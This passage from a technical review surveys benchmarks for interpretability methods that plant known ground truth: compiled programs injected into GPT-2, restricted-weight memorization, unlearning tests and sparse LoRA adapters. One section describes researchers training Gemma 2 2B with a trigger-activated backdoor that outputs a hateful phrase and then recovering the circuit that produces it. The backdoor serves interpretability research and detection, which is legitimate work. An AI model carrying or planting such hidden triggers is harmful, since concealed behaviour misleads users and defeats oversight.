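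Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained another model of this kind for the task with two names and measured AUROC over its connections. They also tested methods on pretrained models, where they had no known circuit and used a behavioural measure instead:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when limited to a proportion $k$ of the connections, and $f$ is that circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit matches the full model. The best possible CMD is zero.

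| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution, average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution, activations from paired prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

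Exact patching had the best behavioural score (CMD) on GPT-2 small but ranked the known connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The two results come from different models, so they do not prove that CMD gives good scores to the wrong circuits. CMD also replaces activations with ones from paired prompts, which favours methods that do the same.

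The AUROC results come from a single small model, and random scores gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Ordinary edge attribution did well here but poorly in InterpBench's own evaluation, which is another reason not to rely on results from one known circuit.

### A known program in GPT-2

Tracr-Injection, which trains a pretrained model to imitate a compiled program, has a more realistic host. In training, Vergara-Browne and Soto gave equal weight to correct answers, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the mismatch with the program, which they measured by the average over layers of

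$$1 - \cos(P h_i,\; c_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the host's residual stream after layer $i$, $c_i$ is the compiled program's, and $P$ is a learned projection between them. After the last matched layer, they also replaced everything outside the projected part of the stream with the corresponding part from another example. This gave the model a strong reason to use the program's variables, since the rest of the stream no longer belonged to the same input.

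The procedure did little harm to the host model, whose perplexity on a collection of Shakespeare's text was 569.7 before training and at most 572.4 afterwards. But the model did not reliably follow the program outside its training data. The copy that counted "x" characters scored 99.2 percent on the standard test, 21.9 percent on strings containing only "x", and 2.8 percent on strings three times as long. A copy trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored 33.3 and 3.5 percent on those two harder tests. On additions with cascading carries, the program-trained copy scored 47.8 percent and the ordinarily fine-tuned copy scored 49.1 percent.

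The bracket task went much better. The program-trained copy scored 98.5 percent on strings of triple length and 99.1 percent on strings with an extra kind of bracket, compared with 88.6 and 84.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. A program can therefore describe one trained model well and another poorly, even when both do well on the standard test.

Researchers could use these models to test whether a method recovers the program's variables. To calculate a circuit's precision and recall, they would first need to find the heads and neurons that compute those variables. Vergara-Browne and Soto proposed benchmarking circuit discovery with injected programs but left that for future research.

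### Restricting which weights can learn

Another approach is to choose the location in advance and let gradient training change only the weights there. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the training data of their four host models ends. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the host, picked a random 1 or 0.1 percent of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the copy had memorized the sentence.

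All five localization methods tested found the trained neurons far more often than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns a mask over many neurons at once. When 0.1 percent of neurons were trained and the method could report 0.5 percent of all neurons, it found more than 80 percent of the trained ones in three of the four hosts. Random guessing would find 0.5 percent of them. But because the method reported five times as many neurons as had been trained, a recall of 80 percent corresponds to a precision of only 16 percent.

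Recall was higher with 0.1 percent of neurons trained than with 1 percent. Chang and colleagues suggest that information is easier to find when fewer weights hold it. Larger changes to each weight could also explain the result, and a norm-matched decoy would help separate the two explanations. The location is exact in that no other weights changed, but the trained neurons kept their old input weights and still depend on the rest of the host.

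Chang and colleagues also tested the same methods on text that models had memorized in pretraining. Because they did not know where the models stored this text, they silenced the neurons each method chose and measured how much of the text the model forgot. The methods ranked in the same order as on the planted sentences, which is the best available evidence that a planted test can predict performance on learned knowledge. But silencing the neurons that Hard Concrete chose in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target text and by 14.7 points on other memorized texts. The method may have selected too many neurons, or the texts may share neurons.

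LACUNA planted facts about 1,200 invented people in OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters alongside ordinary language training. Boglioni and colleagues divided the people into six groups and gave each group a separate, random 5 percent of the maskable weights. Text about a person could update only that person's group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. The researchers then used methods for making a model forget facts and checked which weights those methods changed.

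For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method had an AUROC of 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method given the correct weights to change. That method scored 0.915, a practical upper limit for comparison. These results show that a method can suppress a fact without changing the weights in which the model learned it. The scores don't measure circuit discovery, and the low score of AlphaEdit, one of the methods tested, is weak evidence about causal tracing because Boglioni and colleagues chose its layers from earlier research.

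### Backdoors in a planted part of an adapter

The closest test of circuit discovery in a pretrained model comes from Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. TopKLoRA is a LoRA adapter that uses only a few of its internal units at each token. For an input $x$, it adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$$

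to the output of a host matrix, where $r$ is the number of units, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each unit has its own input direction in $A$ and output direction in $B$, much like an MLP neuron's key and value.

Masiak and colleagues attached adapters with 64 units each to 63 matrices across nine layers of Gemma 2 2B. They then trained the model to have a backdoor that made it repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger. Backdoor examples could update only the first $d$ units of each adapter, while ordinary examples could update all 64. Removing the first $d$ units from each adapter eliminated the backdoor on every test prompt.

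Their discovery method ranked units by how much they explained the difference between prompts with and without the trigger, then reported the smallest group from the top of the ranking that passed two tests. Removing the group had to stop the backdoor completely, and keeping only that group had to preserve it, within sampling error. The table gives medians over two or three training runs.

| Planted units per adapter | Units in the circuit found | Share of circuit in the planted set (%) | Share expected by chance (%) |
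|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 98 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 39 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 75 | 42 | 1.6 |
| 8, without restricted training | 200 | 11 | 12.5 |

The last row is a control. In models without restricted training, the method selected the first eight units about as often as chance would predict, so it was not inherently biased toward them. With one planted unit per adapter, the lower shares are partly unavoidable because the planted set has only 63 units and one of the two circuits found had 100.

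Keeping the entire planted set and removing the rest of the adapters preserved the backdoor in only two of the 11 models, although every planted set contained a smaller circuit that worked. Some planted units evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. Recall over the entire planted set would therefore be misleading, because a correct circuit can omit some planted units.

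The host and its learned features are real, but the search covered only the 4,032 adapter units, so the method did not have to find the backdoor among the host's own heads and neurons. Building the prompt pairs also required knowing the trigger.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have scored circuit discovery methods on an analytically planted circuit in a pretrained model. Zeng and colleagues tested detectors on backdoors that began as direct edits, but the task was to identify edited models, not to recover the circuit that produced a model's answer.

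The addition modules by Rivadeneira Quintero would suit such a test, since the editor knows what each added head and neuron computes. Comparing prompts that open the gate with prompts that don't would be too easy, because every added part is inactive in one case and many are active in the other. Comparing two prompts that both open the gate would be harder. For example, 467 + 238 and 463 + 232 have the same hundreds digits, but only the first sum carries into the hundreds column, so the answers begin with 7 and 6. For that first digit, a good method should pick out the parts that compute the carry and the final sum, and leave out the heads that fetch the 4 and the 2.
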